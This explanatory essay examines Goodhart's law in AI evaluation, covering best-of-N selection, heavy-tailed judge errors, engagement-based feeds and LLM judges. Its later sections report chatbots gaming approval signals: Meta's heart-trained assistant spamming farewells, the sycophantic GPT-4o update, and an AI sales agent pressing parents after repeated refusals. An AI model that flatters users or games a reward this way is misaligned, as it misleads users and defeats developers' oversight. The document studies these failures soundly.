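Both premises can be true even if the conclusion is false. The first premise is about the outputs the system produces now, while the conclusion is about the outputs it will produce, or the developer will pick, under pressure to score well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a typical pattern in which a high proxy reward accompanies real quality early in training, but superficial features dominate the score once the outputs become unfamiliar.

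A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how badly the argument can fail. A system produces three kinds of answer, with true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as polish. The answers rate 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 on that feature, so their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, and the worst answer gets the highest score.

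Suppose this worst answer makes up 1% of outputs and the other two kinds are equally common. Across all outputs, score and quality have a high correlation of 0.94. If a developer samples several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the averages are as follows.

| Answers sampled | Average score of the one kept | Average quality of the one kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
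| 10 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Selecting from five samples mostly weeds out the mediocre answers, but selecting from 100 usually picks the rare bad one. The correlation was high despite this problem because the bad answer was too rare to affect it.

If score and quality follow a joint normal distribution, a positive correlation between them is enough to guarantee that outputs with higher scores are better on average, because average quality then rises in a straight line with the score. This holds only while the developer chooses from the same population of outputs, and training changes that population.

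### Picking the best of many

Even in that favourable case, the winner's score tends to overstate its quality. Suppose each output's score is its quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the best of 100 outputs has an expected score of √2 × 2.51, or about 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average only half of that score is quality.

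| Outputs to choose from | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

Selection still works here. Going from 100 outputs to 10,000 raises the winner's quality by almost a full standard deviation. But the overstatement grows just as fast. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general formula:

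$$\text{overstatement} = \sqrt{V(1-\lambda)}\; m_N$$

$V$ is the variance of the error, $\lambda$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality, and $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. In the table, $V = 1$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse, and ordinary noise in the judge's scores is enough to cause it.

The score also becomes less informative among the highest-scoring outputs. Its correlation with quality is 0.71 across all outputs but only 0.30 among the top 1%. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this pattern benign because quality keeps rising even as the measure becomes less useful for telling the best outputs apart.

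The winner's curse does more harm when a developer accepts any change that seems to help. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that lowers quality by one point, measured by a test whose error has a standard deviation of one point. About one time in six, the test will show an improvement. In those cases the error averages 1.53 points, so the developer adopts a harmful change and records an average gain of about half a point.

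### When the gain in quality vanishes

All of this assumed normally distributed errors, which are almost never very large. With heavy-tailed errors, extreme values are rare but still common enough to matter, because the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as $x$ grows.

With normal errors, an output that scores 10 most likely has a quality of about 5 and an error of about 5, because two values of 5 are together more likely than a single value of 10. Suppose instead that the error is at least 1 and exceeds any larger number $x$ with probability $1/x^3$. An error above 10 then occurs once in 1,000 outputs, while a quality above 5 occurs once in 3.5 million, so nearly every output that scores 10 has ordinary quality and a huge error. The developer would do better with a lower threshold, because the average quality is about 1.1 for outputs scoring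 above 4, about 0.3 for those above 10, and about 0.03 for those above 100.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the outputs that meet the required score falls back to the average of all outputs as that score rises. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, average quality instead rises without limit, provided quality has no upper limit.

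They also show that heavy tails can defeat a common safeguard. When developers train a model on a learned reward, they usually penalise it for drifting too far from the original model. With a heavy-tailed reward, a model can reach any average score with almost no penalty by very occasionally producing an output that the judge wildly overrates, even if its other outputs don't improve.

A high initial correlation between score and quality does not protect against a heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, plot a case in which the correlation exceeds 0.99 across all outputs. As selection on the score increases, quality first rises, then drops sharply to where it began. They call Goodhart's law strong when further selection does harm and weak when it is useless. A training run in *Better Call Reward* (2026) is an example of the weak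 form, since the proxy reward climbed steadily while the true reward stayed near zero.

The errors of real judges may not be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences, and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 can't make an enormous error, which rules out the theorem's version of the problem. But quality can still fall, as it did in the example with three kinds of answer, where no score was above 1.

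The errors in that example were not independent of quality, since the worst answers received the largest errors. Real judges may well behave the same way. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence explains why quality fell under optimisation in earlier experiments, even though the reward models tested looked light-tailed.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out a case with normal scores. Correct answers score higher than wrong ones on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, perhaps because some wrong answers are very convincing. Picking the top score helps at first, until the best-scoring wrong answer overtakes the best-scoring correct one at roughly

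$$n^{*} = e^{d^2/2}$$

samples. Here $d$ is the difference between the average scores of correct and wrong answers, divided by the difference between their standard deviations. If correct answers average 1.5 points more and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, $d$ is 3 and the turning point comes at about 90 samples. A developer who tested the judge with ten samples per question would see only the improvement.

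### Noise, bias and deliberate trade-offs

A gap between the judge's score and people's verdicts doesn't by itself show that a proxy has failed. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of the health assistant and keeps the one with the highest average score from the judge, 8.6 out of 10. Physicians then give that version 7.1.

The chosen version may have been lucky with its test questions. In that case, its score will drop when the judge grades its answers to new questions, and a longer test would have reduced the problem. Or the judge may score every version 1.5 points too high. A constant bias doesn't affect the ranking, so the developer has picked the right version and only needs to subtract 1.5 before reporting the score.

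The developer may also have deliberately traded one thing people value for another. If the new version writes shorter answers so that frightened patients will read them, physicians may mark it down for the missing detail. The way to judge this trade-off is to tell patients what the shorter answers leave out and ask which they would rather have.

If the proxy has failed, the judge will keep giving the chosen version high scores on new questions, because that version reliably does something the judge overrates. The gap between score and quality will also be wider for this version than for those the developer rejected. Collecting more scores from the same judge can't reveal the failure.

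### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. A trial that waits for patients to die or have a stroke can take years, so they often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure, cholesterol or tumour size.

The standard cautionary example is the treatment of irregular heartbeats. People who had frequent extra beats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors widely prescribed drugs such as encainide and flecainide, which suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested these two drugs against a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

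In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this was causal Goodhart. The extra beats were partly a sign of a damaged heart. Suppressing them did not repair the damage, and the drugs could themselves cause fatal rhythms. The correlation between extra beats and death was real, but it had been observed in patients whose beats nobody had altered.

Other surrogates, such as blood pressure, have proved reliable. Doctors trust blood pressure because trials have shown that several kinds of drug that lower it also prevent strokes. The equivalent test for an AI judge is whether changes that raise its score also improve people's verdicts. Developers more often report how well the judge and people agree on a fixed set of outputs, which is the kind of evidence doctors had about extra heartbeats. Medical researchers also have the advantage of being able to count deaths, whereas developers have to check one proxy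 against another.

### The case for measuring anyway

People who defend measurement reply that relying on judgment instead is no better. People still make errors without scores, and those errors are harder to see because nobody writes them down. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between clinicians' predictions and simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. Human judgment can also be gamed. The lay readers in Shekar and colleagues' study trusted inaccurate medical answers about as much as doctors' answers, so an assistant tuned to impress them would not need to be accurate.

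This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abandon measures, but it doesn't make a given measure safe to optimise. A judge that scores millions of answers in training puts far more pressure on the assistant than an unaided expert who reads 50 answers a week, so a fault that hardly matters in the expert may matter very much in the judge.

The defenders also point out that some proxies still track quality under optimisation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang support this by showing that when quality has a heavier tail than the error, the score becomes an excellent guide among the top outputs, because an extreme score then usually means extreme quality. Wahi's more practical criterion is that systems tend to satisfy a signal instead of the real goal when the signal is learnable and easier to satisfy. By this criterion, a program that checks mathematical proofs is a good proxy, since the only practical way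 to pass is to write a valid proof. Sounding kind, however, is easier than working out what a patient needs, so a judge of bedside manner is a poor proxy.

For proxies in between, the usual advice is to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version of this, called Goldilocks' law. Under this law, even a proxy with little information about the true goal can improve on the status quo if the system's capabilities are constrained enough, but a sufficiently capable system would cause a catastrophe by maximising it. It is hard to know where to stop. In the example with three kinds of answer, quality peaked at around five samples, but the average score was still rising slowly at 100.

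## Engagement as a measure of what people value

Companies were optimising proxies long before they had AI judges. Social media feeds mostly rank posts by engagement signals, which are records of user actions such as clicking, replying, watching to the end or coming back. This relies on revealed preference, or what people's behaviour suggests they want. The alternative is stated preference, or what people say they want when asked. Feeds are a good place to compare the two because researchers can measure both on the same posts.

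### The case for engagement

Engagement signals are plentiful and take users no extra effort to give. They also record what people choose, rather than what they say they prefer. People can tell a survey that they prefer documentaries without giving anything up, but to spend an hour watching videos they have to forgo whatever else they could have done with that time.

Experiments support ranking by engagement too. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop of academics and staff from seven platforms, collects public results on what happens when a platform switches users to a roughly chronological feed. In 2020, such a switch cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users who had stayed on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The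 platforms also found lower retention (fewer users kept coming back), and the effect lasted for months or years. Coming back is a more deliberate choice than clicking, so retention is harder to dismiss as impulse. These comparisons slightly overstate the effect of ranking by engagement, though, because the ranked feeds also used other signals, such as quality scores.

Platforms can also choose better engagement signals. In 2012, YouTube stopped optimising for clicks alone and added watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention later rose. Workshop participants had generally found that actions requiring effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, were more useful than likes for increasing retention.

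### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* why a platform that only wants to please its users can still make them worse off by giving them more of what they consume. In their example, a party guest finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest wants more, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

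They model a user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts to each post or video, and if the item grabs it, the user goes straight on to the next one. The reflective self decides whether to visit the platform at all, but can end the visit only after an item that fails to grab the impulsive self. The average number of items the user views is

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the average value of the visit to the reflective self is

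$$S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Here $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more, and $p$ is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. $v$ is the average value of an item while the reflective self is interested, and $W$ is what the user's time would be worth elsewhere. On average, the reflective self wants $1/(1-q)$ items, and the user then views another $p/(1-p)$ after she would have liked to stop, losing $W$ on each.

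Suppose $W$ is 1, and the platform starts with content that has $v = 3$, $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0$.

| Content | $v$ | $q$ | $p$ | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to put down | 3 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder still to put down | 3 | 0.8 | 0.91 | 15 | 0 |

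Three of the changes double the time spent, but one doubles the value of the visit and the other two halve it. A platform that measures only the length of the visit can't distinguish between them. The padded content does harm even when users aren't acting on impulse, as when a series of instructional videos takes ten episodes to explain what one could have covered.

In the last row, visits are as long as they can get before the user stops coming. If the platform makes its content any harder to stop consuming, the reflective self decides not to visit at all, and engagement drops from its peak to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

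In the model, retention is also limited evidence of value. The reflective self returns whenever a visit is worth more than zero, so a return visit rules out the worst content but doesn't show whether a visit is worth 5 or 20.

Content that is hard to put down is often more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad for the user. If the value of each item in the example rises from 3 to $3 + p$, a visit is worth the most to the user, 11.5, when $p$ is about 0.55. Engagement is a good proxy when no content is very hard to put down and all of it has about the same value per item.

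To find out which kind of content it has, a platform can ask users how much time they wanted to spend and compare that with the time they spent. In the model, this identifies content that is hard to put down but not padding, because the user of padded content wanted all ten items. To detect padding, the platform has to ask users how worthwhile the visit was.

A defender of engagement can object that the model assumes an answer to the main question by counting the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones and giving no weight to the impulsive self's enjoyment. Someone who enjoys an hour and later calls it a waste of time may be wrong about the hour. The model also shows only that engagement and value can diverge, not that they do on any actual platform.

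### The Twitter audit

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study that looked for such a gap on Twitter in February 2023. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, recruited 806 users, and collected two sets of tweets for each user: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. Without the second set for comparison, an angry feed might just reflect a user's decision to follow angry people.

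The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. They also made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

For each tweet, the researchers also asked users whether they wanted to see others like it. Users rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed, but across all tweets they rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher. That overall improvement is small for an algorithm that greatly increases how much people read, especially since the chronological feed, which shows recent tweets without selecting them for anything, is an easy baseline to beat.

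The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole. The audit also covers only one moment, so it can't show whether the bad feeling lasts. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months.

They then built a third feed from the same tweets, keeping the ten each user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Ranking by stated preference may therefore reinforce views people already hold.

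That analysis was exploratory, and each user had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. Many tweets had equal ratings, and when the researchers broke these ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, the feed contained much less hostility and didn't increase users' exposure to their own side.

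### Letting people design the feed

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24, an age group that relies heavily on feeds for news. Each participant had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react to them as usual. Participants then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to what they would want in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but did not engage more with the reliable ones.

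Part of this result comes from how the researchers chose participants. They kept only people who had engaged with low-quality news and had given that kind of post no more than one coin. Ten coins among eight posts is an average of 1.25 each, so one coin isn't a strong rejection. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 met this definition. The study is better evidence of how people with a gap explain it than of how common the gap is.

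In interviews, the same participants built a feed for a fictional user, such as a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old. Most put trustworthy sources at the top. On average, their feeds resembled a ranking by engagement less than random feeds did. They included political views from both sides about as much as the engagement ranking did, which is more encouraging than the Twitter result. However, people choosing for somebody else may pick what they think others ought to read instead of what they want to read themselves.

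Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, reasoning that a company would want to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which news sources were reliable. People can sincerely prefer accuracy and still be unable to act on that preference, just as a patient can want a safe answer without being able to recognise one.

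Real feeds can be ranked by more abstract preferences. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, in which a language model labelled the posts in participants' own X feeds for 19 basic values, such as caring and achievement. The researchers re-ranked each feed by the values the participant considered important. The new order was almost unrelated to the old one, with an average rank correlation of 0.06 across 188 feeds. Participants could tell the re-ranked feed from the original, but less easily when they had set several values at once. Being able to recognise a feed that reflects their values doesn't show that people prefer it.

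### Problems with asking

Stated preference also has weaknesses. People may give answers that make them look good, which is why Kim and colleagues used fictional users. Platforms get noticeably different answers when they ask users whether a post makes them angry than when they ask whether it would make people angry. According to Cunningham and colleagues, surveyors have long used indirect questions like the second to avoid some kinds of biased answers, but these questions also measure something slightly different.

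Few people answer surveys, and on most platforms only a few per cent of users touch any control over what they see other than the follow button. Whether people use a setting also depends strongly on the default. When hiding like counts was optional, 0.72% of Meta's users hid them, but when the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. Neither figure measures how many people would rather not see like counts. Defaults therefore make revealed preference less reliable too, because it treats leaving a setting unchanged as a choice.

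Surveys reach few users, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would answer. A feed ranked by "stated preference" is therefore ranked mostly by these predictions. One platform told the workshop that its predictions were weak, typically having a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers.

The wording of a survey question strongly affects the answers. If a survey asks whether a post was worth the user's time, nearly everyone chooses 4 or 5 out of 5, so YouTube has used a scale with mostly positive options, up to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose the question to get the answer it wants. Former Facebook employees have said the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

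In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people in 18 countries whether a short video was worth their time, whether it matched their interests, or how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Each question went to a different group and drew about 60,000 to 76,000 responses. The answers were related but far from interchangeable. Average answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about time well spent and 0.58 with answers about interests. The researchers weighted the responses to make up for people who didn't answer, but weighting can correct only for differences that the platform has recorded, such as age, region and past activity.

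The question about returning was favoured because it best predicted whether the user would come back the next day. This makes it useful for measuring retention but weakens it as a check on engagement. Users answer it by predicting their own behaviour, and they can expect to return to something they would rather give up. The guest with the chips, for example, could honestly answer that he was very likely to eat more.

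### What platforms have learned

Quality measures have worked better than these problems might suggest. Platforms use the term for scores that don't depend on who is viewing a post, such as how informative it is or whether it is clickbait. They often find that posts predicted to get high engagement have low quality scores, especially posts about politics and health.

Rewarding quality tends to reduce engagement at first and increase it later. When YouTube ranked trashy and tabloid-style videos lower, people were watching 0.5% less after three weeks, but after three months they were watching more than users without the change. Facebook removed some of its quality measures for a random group of users. After a month, these users were viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active overall. Platforms usually decide whether to launch a change after an experiment of a week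 or two, which would have favoured the wrong version in both cases.

Survey answers also help identify poor content. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would say the posts were worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models predicted retention. But in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention.

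Such evidence has since appeared. In a 14-day live experiment, Bakhshi and colleagues adjusted video rankings using predicted answers to their question about returning, and both retention and engagement rose. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a larger test on Facebook's short videos. Meta asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests. It then trains a small model to predict the answers from the main system's forecasts of likes, watch time and other behaviour, so that it in effect learns which patterns of engagement go with real interest.

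When Meta's older rules identified a video as matching a user's interests, the user agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In a live test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta says that retention also improved but gives no figure.

Engagement and stated preference seem to rise together here, as they do for the salad in Kleinberg and colleagues' example. But the improvement was measured with a survey question about the same thing the model had learned to predict, so some of the gain may be specific to that question. It may not extend to other things people value, since a video can match someone's interests perfectly and still keep them up too late.

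Changes to ranking typically shift broader measures of what people value, such as well-being and political polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Feeds may still affect these outcomes, since an experiment on individual users can't detect changes in what everyone else posts. But these results mean that a platform can improve its survey scores without knowing whether it has improved people's lives.

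### When judged quality misses what people want

A developer who distrusts both clicks and surveys may prefer to have an AI judge score quality directly. But the judge's rubric can also leave out or underweight what matters to people.

*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares rubric scores with purchases at a Chinese matchmaking company, whose consultants sell its services to parents seeking partners for their adult children. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 conversations with human consultants on seven qualities. The parent had bought the service in 25 of them.

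| Judged quality | Correlation with purchase |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 0.18 |
| Product accuracy | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 0.14 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.14 |
| Remembering earlier parts of the conversation | 0.02 |
| Overall score | 0.27 |

Only the correlations for needs and pacing were statistically reliable after a correction for testing seven qualities. The overall score correlated less strongly with buying than needs or pacing did, apparently because it averaged them with qualities that had little to do with buying. The researchers didn't test this difference, which could be chance in a sample this small. New weights, with 40% on pacing and none on memory, raised the overall correlation to 0.35, no better than pacing alone.

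Chen and colleagues attribute the result on memory to the rubric rather than the judge, but a judge that measured memory badly would produce the same result. The judge may also have given a conversation higher marks for pacing because it was visibly heading towards a sale.

Their pilot study shows how easily such comparisons can mislead. Among human consultants alone, higher scores went with more sales. Across all 14 conversations, though, those without a sale had the higher average score, 2.70 against 2.48 out of 5, which made quality seem to put customers off. That higher average included ten conversations with an AI agent, while humans made all three sales. The AI scored well on memory and poorly on pacing. In six of its ten conversations, it kept selling after the parent had refused at least three times.

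A purchase is itself only a proxy for value. The customers were often elderly parents making an expensive decision under emotional pressure, and a skilled seller can persuade people to buy something that won't help them. The study shows that a rubric can miss what leads people to buy, which isn't always what they would value on reflection.

Votes on written answers raise the same difficulty. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit for *Too Good to Be Real?*. They compared votes only between answers to the same question, because all answers to a popular question tend to get more votes. When four AI models ranked real answers, the average correlation with the ranking by votes was between −0.13 and 0.18, where 0 is chance.

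The researchers also asked AI models to write answers aimed at different levels of engagement. To attract more votes, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Real answers with explicit reasoning got slightly fewer votes, while those with emotion and memorable phrasing got more. A program trained on the AI-written answers failed to predict engagement with real ones: the correlation between predicted and actual engagement was −0.07.

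The models' taste shouldn't be dismissed as simply wrong. When 100 people compared ordinary AI-written answers with real ones from the platforms, they preferred the AI-written answer in 60.4% of comparisons, even though they nearly always thought the real one sounded more human. The platforms' votes may partly reflect who wrote an answer and how early it appeared, and comparing answers to the same question doesn't correct for this. People who carefully compare two answers may also value explanations that they would skip while scrolling.

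## User approval as a training signal for chatbots

Many chatbots let users react to a reply with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. These reactions are more deliberate than clicks, but training on them is riskier than ranking a feed by engagement, because training changes what the chatbot writes. Meta and OpenAI have both trained chatbots on such reactions and described what went wrong.

### From a heart to a reward

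Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and they do this for about one message in 1,000. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta turned these hearts into a reward in three steps.

To choose a signal, the team first compared how strongly hearts, thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs correlated with retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days later. When the share of first-day replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. The team controlled for how much people used the chatbot on their first day. But cheerful people may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back, so the result doesn't show that earning more hearts would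 improve retention.

The second step was to train a reward model that predicts hearts. Han and colleagues collected a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it. They picked enough replies with hearts to make up 10% of the data, a hundred times their natural share. A small language model then learned to estimate the probability $p$ that a reply had received a heart, by minimising the average of

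$$-\big[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 if not. A reply with a heart adds 0.11 to the total if the model predicted a heart with probability 0.9, and 2.30 if it predicted one with probability 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most to the total. The zeros are weak evidence, because a user who gives no heart may still have liked the reply.

The reward model predicted hearts well. Given one new reply with a heart and one without, it gave the higher probability to the reply with the heart 85% of the time. The team also used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version.

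In the third step, a much larger model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made it more likely to write answers like the highest-scoring one. Two other reward models, trained on the choices of expert annotators, also scored the answers, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The team trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, then randomly assigned users to them, with at least a million prompts for each.

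| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The rise in hearts is large only in relative terms. Per million replies, the baseline earned about 1,000 hearts and the aggressive version about 1,280. The moderate version's gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though many came from the same people.

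Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also tended to end the conversation. When a user greeted the chatbot partway through a chat, one version replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes answered unclear messages with one farewell after another. Han and colleagues call this habit reward hacking and give "Bye! Sending Love!" as an example.

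Goodbyes probably explain little of the increase in hearts. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Per million replies, the aggressive version wrote about 21,000 more of these messages than the baseline did. If they received hearts at the same rate as in the training data, they would account for only about 20 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone. The biggest gains were in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

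### Why accurate prediction did not help

The reward model correctly predicted which versions would get more hearts, even among those trained on it. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, and users' hearts also rose more for the aggressive version. But hearts were a weak measure of quality, and the correlation between predicted and actual hearts doesn't test how well hearts measure quality.

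Han and colleagues suggest using the reward model to block any new version that would earn fewer hearts. Used alone, this check would have scored the version that kept saying goodbye highest. They recommend combining this check with separate ones for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, since hearts mainly reflect a positive tone.

The ten versions behind the 0.95 correlation also had not been trained to earn hearts. Users tend to give a heart at the end of a chat that went well, when a goodbye is natural, so a goodbye was a sign of a satisfied user. Training made the chatbot say goodbye more often without making more users satisfied, which Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart. Tests on chatbots that said goodbye at the usual moments could not have revealed this problem.

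The signal missed some of what users need. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so training on it did little to make the chatbot accurate. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a response that refuses their request. The team tried to filter such cases out of the data, but this made little difference, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate.

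The team had chosen hearts because they were linked to retention, so retention might have provided an independent check. But Han and colleagues report no retention figures for the three versions.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had similar trouble on a larger scale. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

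According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, and others involved fresher data and the chatbot's memory of past conversations. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users can favour agreeable answers.

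Adding a second reward can have this effect even if the primary reward stays the same. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and the model is trained on the sum of the primary reward and a weighted thumbs reward.

| | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Total, weight 0.2 | Total, weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 8 | 5 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| Agreeable answer | 7 | 8 | 8.6 | 11.0 |

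The primary reward is always higher for the candid answer, but once the weight on thumbs passes one third, training rewards the agreeable one more. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI's account gave no weights. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment and reported no test that removed only the thumbs. Meta's experiment is better evidence of what an approval signal does by itself, because Meta varied only the weight on hearts.

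OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. The new version generally did well in tests on fixed sets of prompts, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gave it to a small random share of them. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the good results, and it decided to launch.

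The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, the same signal it had just added to training. If the model had learned to win approval by agreeing with people, it would have done better in the test too.

OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and watched how people used the new version over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

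Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch checks, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would change how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

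OpenAI still called user feedback critical to its decisions, but did not say how much weight thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have in later models. Long-term satisfaction should be a better target than a reaction to one answer, but users can stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that never tells them they are wrong.

### Whether people like what serves them

Several experiments have since tested whether people prefer sycophantic chatbots. The best known is in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and reported that the models did so "49% more often" than people.

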